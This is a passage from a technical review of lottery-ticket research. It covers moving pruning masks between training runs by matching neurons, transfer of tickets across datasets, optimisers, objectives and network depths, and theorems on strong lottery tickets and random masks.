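On CIFAR-10 the corresponding shares were 30%, 66%, 86% and 78%, but the gaps in the two widest networks were under two points, so small measurement errors change their percentages a lot. Better matching may not be the only reason for the trend, because wider networks also have more spare capacity, which helps with any mask. A network 16 times as wide has roughly 256 times as many weights, and after 97% pruning it still has more than seven times as many as the unpruned standard network. The unpermuted mask's shortfall also shrank with width.

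Matching worked less well on ImageNet. At 90% sparsity, with ResNet-50 rewound to epoch 25 of 80, the ticket reached 70.7% accuracy, the permuted mask 66.4% and the unpermuted mask 64.8%. Matching therefore recovered 27% of the gap between the unpermuted mask and the ticket, and it recovered about the same share at 80% and 95% sparsity. With rewinding to epoch 10, it recovered only 13% at 90% sparsity. Adnan and colleagues suspect poor matching, because they compared activations on only a small part of the training data and a large barrier remained after matching. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, also titled *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Rohan Jain (2025) reported that doubling ResNet-50's width cut this barrier by nearly 57%, but did not give the accuracy of masks at that width.

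Jain also describes an experiment that moved a permuted mask to a different run and a different dataset, from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. With weights rewound to epoch 20 of 50, the permuted mask gave higher accuracy than the unpermuted one at all three sparsities. At 97% sparsity, for example, accuracy was 92.6% with the permuted mask and 90.7% with the unpermuted one. With weights rewound to epoch 10, the unpermuted mask was slightly more accurate at two of the three sparsities. Accuracy varied by up to 2.8 percentage points between repeated runs, so this experiment supports only a tentative conclusion.

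### More varied solutions

As Evci and colleagues had found, retrained tickets mostly relearn the solution they came from, which is why combining the predictions of five hardly improved accuracy. Networks with permuted masks differed in their predictions far more often, and combining them added 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100. Together they were more accurate than the combined tickets, even though each network was less accurate on its own.

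This diversity seems to come from starting each run with different random weights, although Adnan and colleagues present it as an advantage of permuted masks. The networks with unpermuted masks disagreed slightly more, and gained 2.4 and 5.1 points from pooling. Matching makes the individual networks more accurate without making them more alike, but giving each run its own mask still produced the best combined accuracy, by about 1.5 points.

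This diversity also means that a permuted mask leads run B to "the same" solution only in a limited sense. Adnan and colleagues plotted the error around three solutions for ResNet-20 at four times the standard width. After they reordered the neurons, the original ticket and the network with the permuted mask were in the same low-error region, but networks in one region can still make different predictions on many images.

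### Whether pruning leaves the dense network's region

Both studies match the neurons of dense networks and then use that matching to move a sparse mask. This works best if run A's pruned solution stays in the same region as its dense one. Paul and colleagues had found that small moves can add up over many rounds of pruning, until a barrier separates the last sparse network from the dense one.

Adnan and colleagues disagree, arguing that the barrier comes from variance collapse, the shrinking of signals in an averaged network. After they corrected the signals with REPAIR, the barrier between the dense network and its pruned versions stayed small up to 90% sparsity.

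The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Paul and colleagues measured the barrier along the plain straight line, while REPAIR changes the networks along it. The new result also comes from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, whereas Paul and colleagues found their clearest break on ImageNet. There is more direct evidence for moving masks: matching the neurons of dense networks aligned sparse VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks better than matching the sparse networks directly. The dense matching remains useful after heavy pruning, whether or not the barrier is strictly zero.

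### The second run still needs training

Both studies first trained run B in full to find the matching, then went back to an early step, so neither produced a sparse network directly from new random weights. Once B is trained, a researcher could simply prune it, so the method saves the later rounds of pruning but not the dense training run. Adnan and colleagues say they aimed to explain why masks fail to transfer, not to make training more efficient.

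One experiment, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, tested whether a shorter second run would be enough. It matched the finished run A to run B after 5, 20, 50 or 100 epochs instead of 200. At 90% sparsity, matching at epoch 5 gave 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for matching at the end and 88.8% for the unpermuted mask. At 95% sparsity, matching at epoch 5 gave almost none of the benefit of matching at the end. Differences between repeated runs were often as large as these effects, so early matching looks possible but unproven.

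Starting from step zero worked poorly even with a full matching. For the wider ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, the ticket reached 72.5% from step zero, the permuted mask 72.2% and the unpermuted mask 72.0%. When all three started from epoch 10, the ticket gained 4.0 points, the permuted mask 2.0 and the unpermuted mask 0.6. A mask that fits run B's solution helps little until B's early training has brought the weights within reach of that solution. From step zero, the sparse network may move toward a different region from the one the matching applies to.

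Lowering the learning rate can make tickets work from step zero, but it may make neurons harder to match. Sharma and colleagues trained VGG-16 at a peak rate of 0.001, one hundredth of their usual rate. At this rate, copies with identical initial weights ended in the same region, but neither matching method could connect runs with different initial weights. Both methods are approximate, so a suitable reordering of the neurons may still exist.

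### The missing random-mask control

Both studies compared permuted masks with unpermuted ones, and Sharma's team also tried one-cut pruning, but neither study tested random masks with the same layer densities. The unpermuted mask controls for density, so the experiments show that matching the neurons matters. A well-designed random mask might still do as well as a permuted one, so it remains unclear whether a learned mask is worth moving.

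In Kuhn and colleagues' convolutional networks, shuffling the mask within each layer reduced accuracy only slightly. Gadhikar and colleagues concluded that, without the right weight signs, layer densities determine how well a sparse network trains. Their method worked best with a random mask that had balanced densities. Their uniform random mask reached 71.6% on ImageNet at 90% sparsity from new random weights, higher than either the permuted mask or the original ticket in the ResNet-50 experiments above. The figures are not directly comparable because the training recipes differ. Still, the permuted masks may have had poor layer densities because they came from pruning with one threshold for the whole network.

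It's also unclear which part of a permuted mask helps. Matching gives the most connections to the neurons in B that correspond to A's most heavily connected neurons, and this could improve accuracy even if it didn't matter which individual connections each neuron kept. An experimenter could test this by matching the neurons and then shuffling each neuron's connections while keeping their number fixed.

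### Why the two studies differ

One study found masks that transferred without loss and the other found partial transfer. Most of this conflict comes from the ResNets, since the two studies' results for VGG networks are close. In VGG-11 at 90% sparsity, with weights rewound to epoch 50, Adnan and colleagues measured 91.1% accuracy for the original ticket, 91.0% for the permuted mask and 89.8% for the unpermuted mask.

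VGG networks have many more weights than a standard ResNet-20, so they tolerate an imperfect mask better. Frankle and colleagues found that VGG-16 tickets matched the dense network down to 1.2% density, compared with 13.4% for ResNet-20. A moved VGG-16 mask at 6.9% density is therefore well above that architecture's limit, while a ResNet-20 mask at 10% is too sparse for even the original ticket to match the dense network. In the CIFAR-10 table above, that ticket scored 91.15% and the dense network scored 92.76%.

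Sharma's team asked whether the permuted mask reached the dense network's accuracy, while Adnan's team mainly compared it with the original ticket. At moderate sparsity, a permuted mask can match the dense network and still do worse than the original ticket, if the ticket is more accurate than the dense network.

The two teams also made their masks differently. Sharma's team rewound and retrained the network in each round. Adnan's team continued from the trained weights, with 50 epochs per round at a low learning rate, and rewound only when testing the final mask. Adnan's team matched neurons by their activations. Sharma's team found activation matching more reliable in general, but their masks tolerated more pruning with weight matching. Network size is the most likely explanation, but this isn't established because nobody has varied these choices one at a time.

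### Better matching and looser forms of reuse

A better matching algorithm might close part of the remaining gap. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) tests a new one by shuffling a network's neurons and trying to restore their order. Both the new method and ordinary weight matching recovered every neuron in VGG-11 and ResNet-18, so existing algorithms can already find an exact correspondence when there is one. Independent runs are harder to match because a neuron in one may have no exact counterpart in the other, or may share its role with several neurons.

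Instead of a one-to-one pairing, *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) proposes a learned matrix that converts importance scores for one model's components into scores for another's. The converted scores form a soft mask with values between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the matrix until the components with high values restore the second model's normal behaviour. The method is designed to find components that matter in a finished model, so it does not test whether a sparse network can be retrained.

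Different runs may also share a statistical pattern of connections even if the individual connections differ. *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis* (2025) examined masks that four methods produce before training, with 100 trials per setting. It sorted neurons by their number of connections and found that each method's masks approached a characteristic pattern of densities as the networks became wider. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (2026) reports that for one of these methods, SNIP, the average of 100 sorted masks was visually indistinguishable from the predicted pattern at widths of 2,000 neurons or more. An experimenter could draw a new mask from such a pattern for each run without matching neurons. But these patterns reflect the pruning method more than anything the network has learned, and magnitude pruning before training gives a uniform pattern, as random pruning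 does.

All the permuted-mask results above come from convolutional image classifiers. Masks are likely to be harder to transfer between transformers, partly because reordering neurons does not account for the symmetries of their attention heads. Transformer masks may also be less informative. Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026), in *HORST*, report that pruning reduces accuracy more in transformers than in convolutional networks, and they attribute this to AdamW, the optimiser usually used to train transformers. AdamW tends to make weights more similar in size, so it is less clear which ones magnitude pruning should remove. Two transformer runs could then produce different masks even after a perfect matching, because small differences in training would decide which of many similar weights are kept.

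## Moving tickets to other datasets, tasks and optimisers

Iterative pruning would take less compute per task if one ticket could be reused for many tasks. Tickets found on large photo datasets perform almost as well as tickets found on the target dataset. In nearly all of these experiments, however, researchers transferred the early weights along with the mask, so the neurons kept their order. The results are therefore only weak evidence of how well a mask would work in an independent run.

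### Transfer among six image datasets

In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) pruned VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on six image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes). They ran 30 rounds of pruning, which left about 0.1% of the weights. They rewound the remaining weights to their values at epoch 1 on the four small datasets and epoch 3 on the two large ones. To test a ticket on another dataset, they gave it a new random output layer, because the number of classes differs between datasets, and trained it on the new data. They repeated everything with six random seeds.

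In their easiest test, they divided CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 images. Tickets from one half worked well on the other. With ResNet-50, though, tickets from either half did worse than random ones at low sparsity.

Tickets from ImageNet and Places365 performed close to the target dataset's own tickets on all six datasets, though a small gap often remained. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. Dataset size did not fully explain this, because CIFAR-100 tickets did better than CIFAR-10 tickets although both datasets have 50,000 training images. On Fashion-MNIST, a transferred ticket could beat the dataset's own. VGG-19 is far too large for that task, and at low sparsity it overfitted badly with Fashion-MNIST tickets but not with tickets from other datasets.

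Morcos and colleagues also moved VGG-19 tickets between two optimisers, SGD with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The moved tickets did about as well as tickets made with the new optimiser, with one exception. At low sparsity, tickets moved from SGD to Adam did worse than random tickets, although they did clearly better than random tickets at high sparsity.

### The early weights and the control

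Morcos and colleagues moved each mask together with its early weights, so these experiments do not show that a mask works on new weights. Their random control scattered the mask over the whole network and also redrew the weights, so a transferred ticket could beat it because of its particular connections, its layer densities or its weights. *Universality of Winning Tickets* (2021) makes the related point that the usual transfer test does not readily identify which parts of a ticket two tasks share.

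The early weights have also had some training on the source data. With batches of 512 images, three epochs of ImageNet take about 7,500 steps, while one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes about 100. Some of the advantage of large datasets may therefore be ordinary pretraining. This cannot explain why CIFAR-100 tickets beat CIFAR-10 tickets, since both had the same number of early steps. Masks also transfer between tasks in pretrained language models such as BERT, where the shared starting point is much further along in training.

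In an appendix, Morcos and colleagues tested the mask separately from the weights, but only on CIFAR-10 and without any transfer. They redrew the weights and trained with three versions of the ticket's mask, all of which did worse than the ticket itself. The intact mask did best, shuffling it within each layer hurt somewhat, and shuffling it across the whole network hurt a great deal. So most of the mask's benefit on new weights came from the fraction of weights it kept in each layer, as Kuhn and colleagues later found in their convolutional networks.

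The appendix also helps interpret the main result. On CIFAR-10, the complete ticket outperformed the same mask applied to new weights, and tickets from ImageNet performed almost as well as the complete ticket. The ImageNet tickets therefore probably had some advantage beyond good layer densities, but it may have come from their weights rather than their masks.

### Medical images and paintings

Transfer is less reliable when the target images are not ordinary photographs. In *On the Transferability of Winning Tickets in Non-Natural Image Datasets*, Sabatelli, Kestemont and Geurts (2020) found ResNet-50 tickets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, then trained them on microscope images of cells and tissue and on pictures of artworks. The target datasets were small, with 522 to 4,881 training images each. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over four seeds, for the best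 of 31 sparsities.

| Target dataset | Unpruned network | CIFAR-10 ticket | CIFAR-100 ticket | Fashion-MNIST ticket | Target's own ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-LBA (cells) | 71.9 | 79.2 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| Lung tissue | 84.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Mouse-LBA (cells) | 48.2 | 74.2 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 68.2 |
| Bone marrow | 64.7 | 71.8 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 72.6 |
| Artist of a work | 45.9 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
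| Type of artwork | 41.4 | 58.6 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 50.4 |

The target's own ticket beat the transferred tickets on three of the four medical datasets, though on bone marrow the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. On art, every transferred ticket beat it. Every ticket also beat the unpruned network. Taking the best result from 31 sparsities favours the tickets in that comparison, but is unlikely to explain leads of 20 points.

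Sabatelli and colleagues suggest that medical images differ more from natural photographs than artworks do. The Fashion-MNIST results don't fit this well, because small grey pictures of clothing have little in common with paintings, yet tickets found on them beat the art datasets' own tickets by 5 and 8 points. Perhaps 3,000 artworks are too few to produce a good ticket, but size cannot be the whole explanation either, since the medical datasets were about as small and their own tickets mostly outperformed transferred ones.

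Tickets transferred well from related datasets. Those found on Human-LBA did as well on Mouse-LBA as tickets found on Mouse-LBA itself, and they could be pruned further. Tickets found on one set of artists also did better on a second set than the second set's own tickets. CIFAR networks moved to Human-LBA did worse overall with their final trained weights than with their early ones. More training on the source dataset therefore does not always help, which is some evidence against the idea that transferred tickets are only a form of pretraining.

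*Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2025) tested transfer in deepfake detection by moving subnetworks from a larger dataset to a smaller one. At 60% sparsity, MesoNet, a small detector, reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for the dense version. If half the images are fake, guessing would give 50%, so the dense version's accuracy is easy to match. A five-layer convolutional network reached 76.1% at 80% sparsity. Comparing a subnetwork with the dense network cannot show whether its accuracy comes from the mask or the weights.

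### Product reviews

Desai, Zhan and Aly (*Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, 2019) trained small convolutional networks to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in five product categories: books, electronics, films, CDs and home goods. They moved masks between categories and trained from either the source network's initial weights or newly drawn ones.

Networks with the original weights and those with new weights performed about equally well up to roughly 90% sparsity, though new weights did better overall for masks from book reviews. At extreme sparsity, networks with the original weights were more accurate and varied less between runs. Masks from books and electronics lost 3 to 5% compared with the target category's own tickets at sparsities up to 90%. Masks from CD reviews beat the target's own tickets even above 99% sparsity, which Desai and colleagues say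 may be a coincidence.

Layer densities cannot explain differences between these masks, because the researchers removed the same share of weights from every layer. But they did not test a random mask. If any mask that keeps 10% of the weights is good enough for this task, the moved masks could have worked without containing any useful information.

There is also reason to expect some real transfer here. The networks shared a vocabulary of 8,000 word pieces, each with its own row of 417 weights in the first layer. These rows make up about 83% of the network, and each row refers to the same word piece whatever the seed. A mask could therefore record which word pieces matter for judging a review, and that information would still apply after the weights were redrawn. Shuffling the mask within the first layer would test this.

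### Agents that learn by trial and error

Fixed inputs also matter in reinforcement learning, in which a network (the agent) learns to choose actions that earn reward. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pruned agents for video games, a grid maze and simulated robots. They used three controls. The first shuffled the kept starting weights within each layer but not the mask, the second shuffled both, and the third used a random mask with new weights and did not preserve the fraction of weights kept in each layer.

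In fully connected agents, shuffling the weights did little harm, but shuffling the mask as well did a lot of harm. The mask's connections therefore mattered more than the starting weights, the reverse of most results for image classifiers. The weights mattered more in convolutional agents.

The first layer explains part of the difference. In the maze, pruning cut off inputs for places the enemies could never reach. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, it removed the cart's position and speed and kept the pole's angle and angular velocity. A simulated walker reached full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs.

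Vischer and colleagues then reused only this part of the mask, training otherwise dense agents on the inputs that pruning had kept. In the maze, these agents learned as quickly as agents with every input. This kind of reuse needs no neuron matching because inputs keep the same order in every run. However, the example only covers new agents on the same task, and they could not tell whether masks in deeper layers have a similar meaning.

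Even the input mask depends partly on the initialisation. A common scheme gives smaller starting weights to layers with many inputs, so a single pruning threshold removes more of their weights. Vischer and colleagues identified the unnecessary inputs more reliably when they made the first layer's starting weights ten times smaller.

### Training without gradients

Evolution strategies train a network without computing gradients. They keep a mean and a spread for each weight, draw many candidate networks, score them, and shift the means towards the better ones. In *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization*, Lange and Sprekeler (2023) found winning tickets for this kind of training too, and moved them in three ways:

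- They moved tickets to a related task, from clothing images to handwritten digits and from one simulated four-legged robot to a heavier one. The tickets beat random pruning but not the new task's own tickets at high sparsity.
- They moved tickets between evolution strategies, where the tickets often matched those made with the new strategy.
- They moved tickets to gradient training. The benefit was small where gradient training's own tickets were better to begin with, but in very sparse networks the moved tickets sometimes beat them.

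Evolved tickets also differ from the tickets of Lange and Sprekeler's gradient-trained networks in which solutions they lead to. Evci and colleagues found that ordinary tickets tend to return to the solution they came from. Evolved tickets ended in different low-loss regions from run to run and still trained well, so a ticket can help without leading training back to one old solution. The benefit may come from the ticket's layer densities, since the random networks in the comparison matched only its overall sparsity.

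### Other training objectives

Tickets can also move between networks that share an architecture but are trained on different objectives. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses images and reconstructs them with a decoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The decoder and the generator can have identical layers. In *Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models*, Kalibhat, Balaji and Feizi (2020) moved tickets between them in both directions. Over five runs, the moved tickets produced images about as good as those from each model's own tickets, up to about 80% sparsity.

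The early weights seem to matter here. When Kalibhat and colleagues kept the mask but redrew the weights, the network did worse than the complete ticket at high sparsity. They interpret the transfer as evidence that one set of starting weights could suit many generative models.

Kuhn and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, moving tickets from ordinary networks into Bayesian ones by copying each ticket's weights into the means of the weight distributions. The moved tickets nearly matched Bayesian tickets in ResNet-18 and VGG-11 but fell short of ordinary tickets in the small vision transformer. Moving a ticket can be much faster than pruning a Bayesian network directly. By the team's measured run times, 20 rounds of Bayesian pruning take about 24 hours for VGG-11, while 20 ordinary rounds and one Bayesian run take about five and a half hours.

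### Networks of a different depth

A mask does not fit a network with more layers, but ResNets consist of repeated blocks, so an experimenter can resize the mask by copying or dropping whole blocks. In *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) did this with both the mask and the early weights. To stretch a ResNet-20 ticket to ResNet-32, for example, they duplicated two blocks in each stage. They left the input layer, the output layer and the first block of each stage unchanged.

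The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent at 74% sparsity, from one run each.

| Network | ResNet-26 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 72.56 | 73.77 |
| Its own ticket | 72.94 | 74.20 |
| Ticket from ResNet-18 | 71.29 | 71.86 |
| Ticket from ResNet-26 | – | 73.37 |
| Ticket from ResNet-34 | 72.47 | – |
| Its own mask, new weights | 66.97 | 68.36 |
| Its own mask shuffled within layers, early weights | 67.07 | 68.68 |

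Tickets moved between ResNet-26 and ResNet-34 scored less than a point below the target network's own ticket, while those from ResNet-18 scored 1.65 and 2.34 points below it. In the last two rows, a mask from seven rounds of pruning, used with new weights, performed about the same as a shuffled mask with the early weights. Both scored about six points below the network's own ticket.

On CIFAR-10, transfer usually got worse as the difference in depth grew, and tickets stretched from ResNet-14 to ResNet-44 or deeper did no better than methods that prune before training. Chen and colleagues also trained pairs of stretched ResNet-32 tickets with different data orders. Along the straight line between the two trained networks' weights, the largest drop in accuracy was 8.7 points for tickets from ResNet-20 and 69.7 points for tickets from ResNet-14. They found changing a network's width much harder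 than changing its depth.

With ResNet-20, a ticket found on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, lost 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 compared with CIFAR-10's own ticket. A ticket moved from CIFAR-10 to SVHN lost only 0.5 points. This agrees with the finding that more varied data produce more reusable tickets.

### A prior for natural images or good layer densities

Morcos and colleagues concluded that tickets contain a general bias that helps networks learn from natural images. A simpler explanation is that pruning finds good layer densities, which depend more on the architecture than on the images. Four versions of a ticket, all trained on the target dataset, would separate these explanations:

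| Mask | Source's early weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source mask | The complete ticket | The mask alone |
| Source mask shuffled within layers | Densities and weights | Densities alone |

If layer densities are enough, all four versions should do about equally well. If the particular connections matter by themselves, the intact mask should beat the shuffled one on new weights. If the useful information is in the weights, both versions in the last column should do worse.

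None of the studies above ran all four versions between two image datasets. Desai and colleagues ran the top row on text. Chen and colleagues came closest when they moved a ticket from ResNet-32 to ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. They replaced the weights, the mask or both with random ones, and above 80% sparsity the complete ticket consistently beat all three variants. In that case, neither good densities nor the mask without its weights was enough to match the complete ticket.

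The last column has a further problem, because a mask that holds information about natural images could still fail on new weights unless the experimenter permutes it first. Rohan Jain did this when transferring a mask from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, and layer densities cannot explain the permuted mask's lead with later rewinding. But results varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion, so this is only a first sign that a mask can carry more than layer densities to a new dataset and new weights at once.

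## What theorems and toy models say

Theorists have proved that a network with random weights contains a good subnetwork, which is picked out by a mask chosen to fit those weights. They have also proved that a random mask can support a good network if the weights are then chosen to fit the mask. Neither kind of theorem guarantees that a mask from one training run will help another, and the first helps explain why it often won't, because the mask is fitted to one particular set of weights.

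### Strong lottery tickets

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that, unlike an ordinary winning ticket, performs well without any training of its random weights. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that such subnetworks exist. Its theorem concerns a target ReLU network with bounded weights, width *d* and depth *l*, and a second network that is twice as deep and has random weights between −1 and 1. If the second network is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask brings its output within ε of the target's on every input of norm at most 1. The masked network needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

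The width in this proof grows roughly as d⁵l²/ε², far more than experiments seemed to need. Ramanujan and colleagues had already found a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020), Pensia, Nagle and colleagues reduced the width to about d·log(dl/min{ε, δ}) and proved that some two-layer targets require nearly this much. In *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020), Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata independently reached a logarithmic bound on the number of neurons per target weight. *Most Activation Functions Can Win the Lottery Without Excessive Depth* (2022) then showed that the random network needs only one more layer than the target, rather than twice as many.

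In *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) extended the theory to weights stored with limited precision, where a subnetwork can sometimes copy the target exactly. They stress that the target exists only for the proof and is unknown in practice.

### The proof for a single weight

Suppose the target simply multiplies its input by a number *w*. Give the random network *n* hidden neurons with incoming weights a₁, …, aₙ, set every outgoing weight to 1, and ignore the ReLU. If pruning keeps the neurons in a set S, the network computes

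(Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ) · x,

so the mask has to pick out random numbers that add up to nearly *w*. Malach and colleagues looked for individual random weights close to the value they needed, which takes about 1/ε draws. Pensia and colleagues allowed several to be added together. Since *n* numbers have 2ⁿ subsets, a number of draws proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, by a theorem that George Lueker published in 1998. To handle the ReLU, they write wx as σ(wx) − σ(−wx) and approximate the two parts separately. This requires two random layers for each target layer.

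An example with w = 0.3 and four neurons shows what happens when the weights change.

| Neuron | First draw | Its mask | Second draw | Its mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Each mask gives exactly 0.3 on its own draw, but the first mask gives −1.2 on the second draw. A mask is chosen to fit one set of random numbers, so a new set generally needs a different mask.

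A symmetry argument extends this to whole networks. Reversing the sign of every weight into an output neuron reverses that output and gives an equally likely draw of the weights. If the target's output exceeds ε in size on some input, a fixed mask can't succeed on both draws, so it can succeed on at most half of all draws for one output and at most one in 1,024 for ten outputs. The theorems guarantee that a single random network contains a good subnetwork for every target of a given shape, but each target gets its own mask.

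### Finding strong tickets

These are existence results, and Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. The usual search method, edge-popup, freezes the weights, gives each one a trainable score and keeps those with the highest scores. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) tested edge-popup on Fashion-MNIST with a small fully connected network. The untrained subnetwork's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, depending on the density they chose for each layer (the fraction of its weights that are kept). Their own method lets the densities emerge during the search, which made the results much more stable. But at 90% sparsity it reached 78.0%, about the same as the 77.7% from edge-popup with uniform densities.

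Applying masks from ordinary pruning to untrained weights also gives above-chance accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues had found with handwritten digits. Christopherson and colleagues got 64.2% accuracy at 90% sparsity with masks from iterative magnitude pruning, compared with 8.9% with random masks.

High accuracy before training matters less once training begins. Subnetworks from the new method improved only from 82.5% to 83.4% with training, while those from SNIP and GraSP started near chance and rose above 83%. The strong-ticket theorems concern a subnetwork's output before any training, so they don't rule out training a mask successfully on new weights.

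### One mask for many tasks

A result by Burkholz and colleagues sounds more favourable to reuse. They proved that there are universal tickets, subnetworks that serve a whole family of tasks without further training. For example, such a subnetwork could compute simple functions, such as powers of the inputs, that are then combined differently for each task.

The universality is across tasks, though, and the proof again uses subset sums to fit the mask to the random weights. The result therefore supports the idea that a mask can transfer to a new dataset together with its early weights, but it doesn't show that the same mask would work in a network with different random weights.

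### Random masks in wider networks

In *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023) drew a random mask before choosing the weights. They proved that, with high probability, some choice of weights makes the masked network equal to a given target network, if the masked network has one more layer than the target and is wide enough.

Their construction replaces each target neuron with *q* copies. If the mask keeps each connection with probability *p*, a neuron in the next layer fails to connect to any of the copies with probability (1 − p)^q. For a layer with *m* target connections and an allowed failure probability δ, it is enough to have

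q ≥ log(2m/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)).

This formula applies to the second layer of a two-layer target. With 128 hidden neurons, ten outputs and δ = 0.001, it requires 22 copies of each hidden neuron at 50% sparsity, 141 at 90% and 1,469 at 99%. The extra width therefore grows slowly with the size of the target but is large at high sparsity. A lower bound shows that some dependence on sparsity is unavoidable, at least for networks with one hidden layer.

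| Theorem | What comes first | What has to suit it | Size relative to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Random weights | A mask | Polynomially wider, twice as deep |
| Pensia and colleagues | Random weights | A mask | Logarithmically wider, twice as deep |
| Gadhikar and colleagues, trained weights | A random mask | Weights | Wider at higher sparsity, one extra layer |
| Gadhikar and colleagues, strong tickets | Random weights and a random mask | A second mask inside the first | Wider still, one extra layer |

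Only the third row concerns a fixed mask whose weights can change. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will reach them from a new random start. It also covers random masks, so it gives no reason to take a mask from another run.

In practice, random masks worked without the extra width until sparsity became extreme. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with a random mask that gave each layer about the same number of weights reached 93.2% accuracy at 90% sparsity, 89.3% at 99% and 68.7% at 99.9%. Random masks with the layer densities found by iterative magnitude pruning reached 90.0%, 90.2% and 10% at the same sparsities, and 10% is no better than guessing.

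Gadhikar and colleagues also started iterative pruning from a random mask instead of a dense network. In ResNet-18, they removed 70% of the weights at random, then pruned to 90% sparsity, and reached 93.5% accuracy with balanced layers, compared with 93.4% when starting dense. Most of the zeros in a mask at that sparsity may therefore be arbitrary, and if a transplanted mask works at moderate sparsity, its success may depend little on the run it came from.

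### A renormalisation account of transfer

The theorems establish what masks and weights can do, while *Universality of Winning Tickets* measures the effects of iterative pruning. It uses renormalisation, a method from physics that repeatedly replaces a system's fine detail with a coarser description. Some quantities grow under this process and others shrink. Physical systems in which the same quantities grow behave alike near a phase transition, even if made of different materials.

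Here each round of pruning is one step of coarsening. For each layer or block *i*, the paper tracks its share of the total size of the surviving weights after *n* rounds:

Mᵢ(n) = Σ_{j in i} |mⱼθⱼ| / Σₖ |mₖθₖ|.

If this share changes by a roughly constant factor each round, a factor above 1 makes the block "relevant" and a factor below 1 makes it "irrelevant". Networks with the same relevant blocks should be able to exchange tickets, but networks with different relevant blocks might also be able to.

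In ResNet-50, the shares of the first three blocks grew on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the last block's share shrank, which is consistent with the known transfer of tickets between these datasets. But the shares add up to 1, so at least one must shrink when others grow. The rates also differed between the datasets. The last block's exponent, which is negative when its share shrinks, was −0.68 on CIFAR-10 and −0.05 on CIFAR-100, or −0.10 and −0.16 when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The exponents were nearly identical across ten language tasks, but all ten runs started from the same pretrained BERT model. Each of these figures comes from a single experiment.

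The account may also explain why stretched tickets from small ResNets transferred poorly in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the first stage of ResNet-14 and ResNet-20, every block the paper measured gained share, while in deeper networks some blocks gained share and others lost it. Copying blocks from a small network therefore gives the larger one the wrong balance.

This theory is mostly about layer densities. Shuffling the surviving weights within a layer leaves Mᵢ unchanged, so Mᵢ carries no information about particular connections. Counting the surviving weights in each block, instead of adding up their sizes, gave similar results. So two networks could have all the same exponents and still need entirely different masks.

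### A toy model with readable features

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained small networks on a logical task to see what particular connections contribute. Each input is true or false, and each clause contains four of them. The correct answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one clause are true.

The network mixes the inputs with a matrix C₀ and passes the result to a hidden layer with weights W₁. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ gives each hidden neuron's effective weight on each original input. A neuron has four effective weights per clause, and training tends to arrange their signs in one of two patterns, which Bebchuk and Shavit call codes. Neurons that push the answer towards yes have four positive weights, so they respond most strongly when the whole clause is true. Neurons that push towards no have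 one positive and three negative weights. A "site" is one neuron paired with one clause, and its distance from a code is how many of its four weights have the wrong sign or are too small.

The main comparison used 32 hidden neurons with half of the first-layer weights removed. The ticket's mask was derived from a trained dense network by estimating each weight's importance instead of using its magnitude. Every neuron kept the same number of weights in both the ticket and the random mask, so layer densities can't explain the difference between them.

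| Measure | Random mask | Ticket, initial weights | Ticket, weights from epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy after retraining | 73.6% | 76.7% | 76.9% |
| All sites within one error of a code before retraining | 37.0% | 37.1% | 39.4% |
| Final code sites within one error before retraining | 54.6% | 69.3% | 78.9% |
| Dense network's codes recovered on the same neuron | 20.0% | 52.8% | 54.3% |

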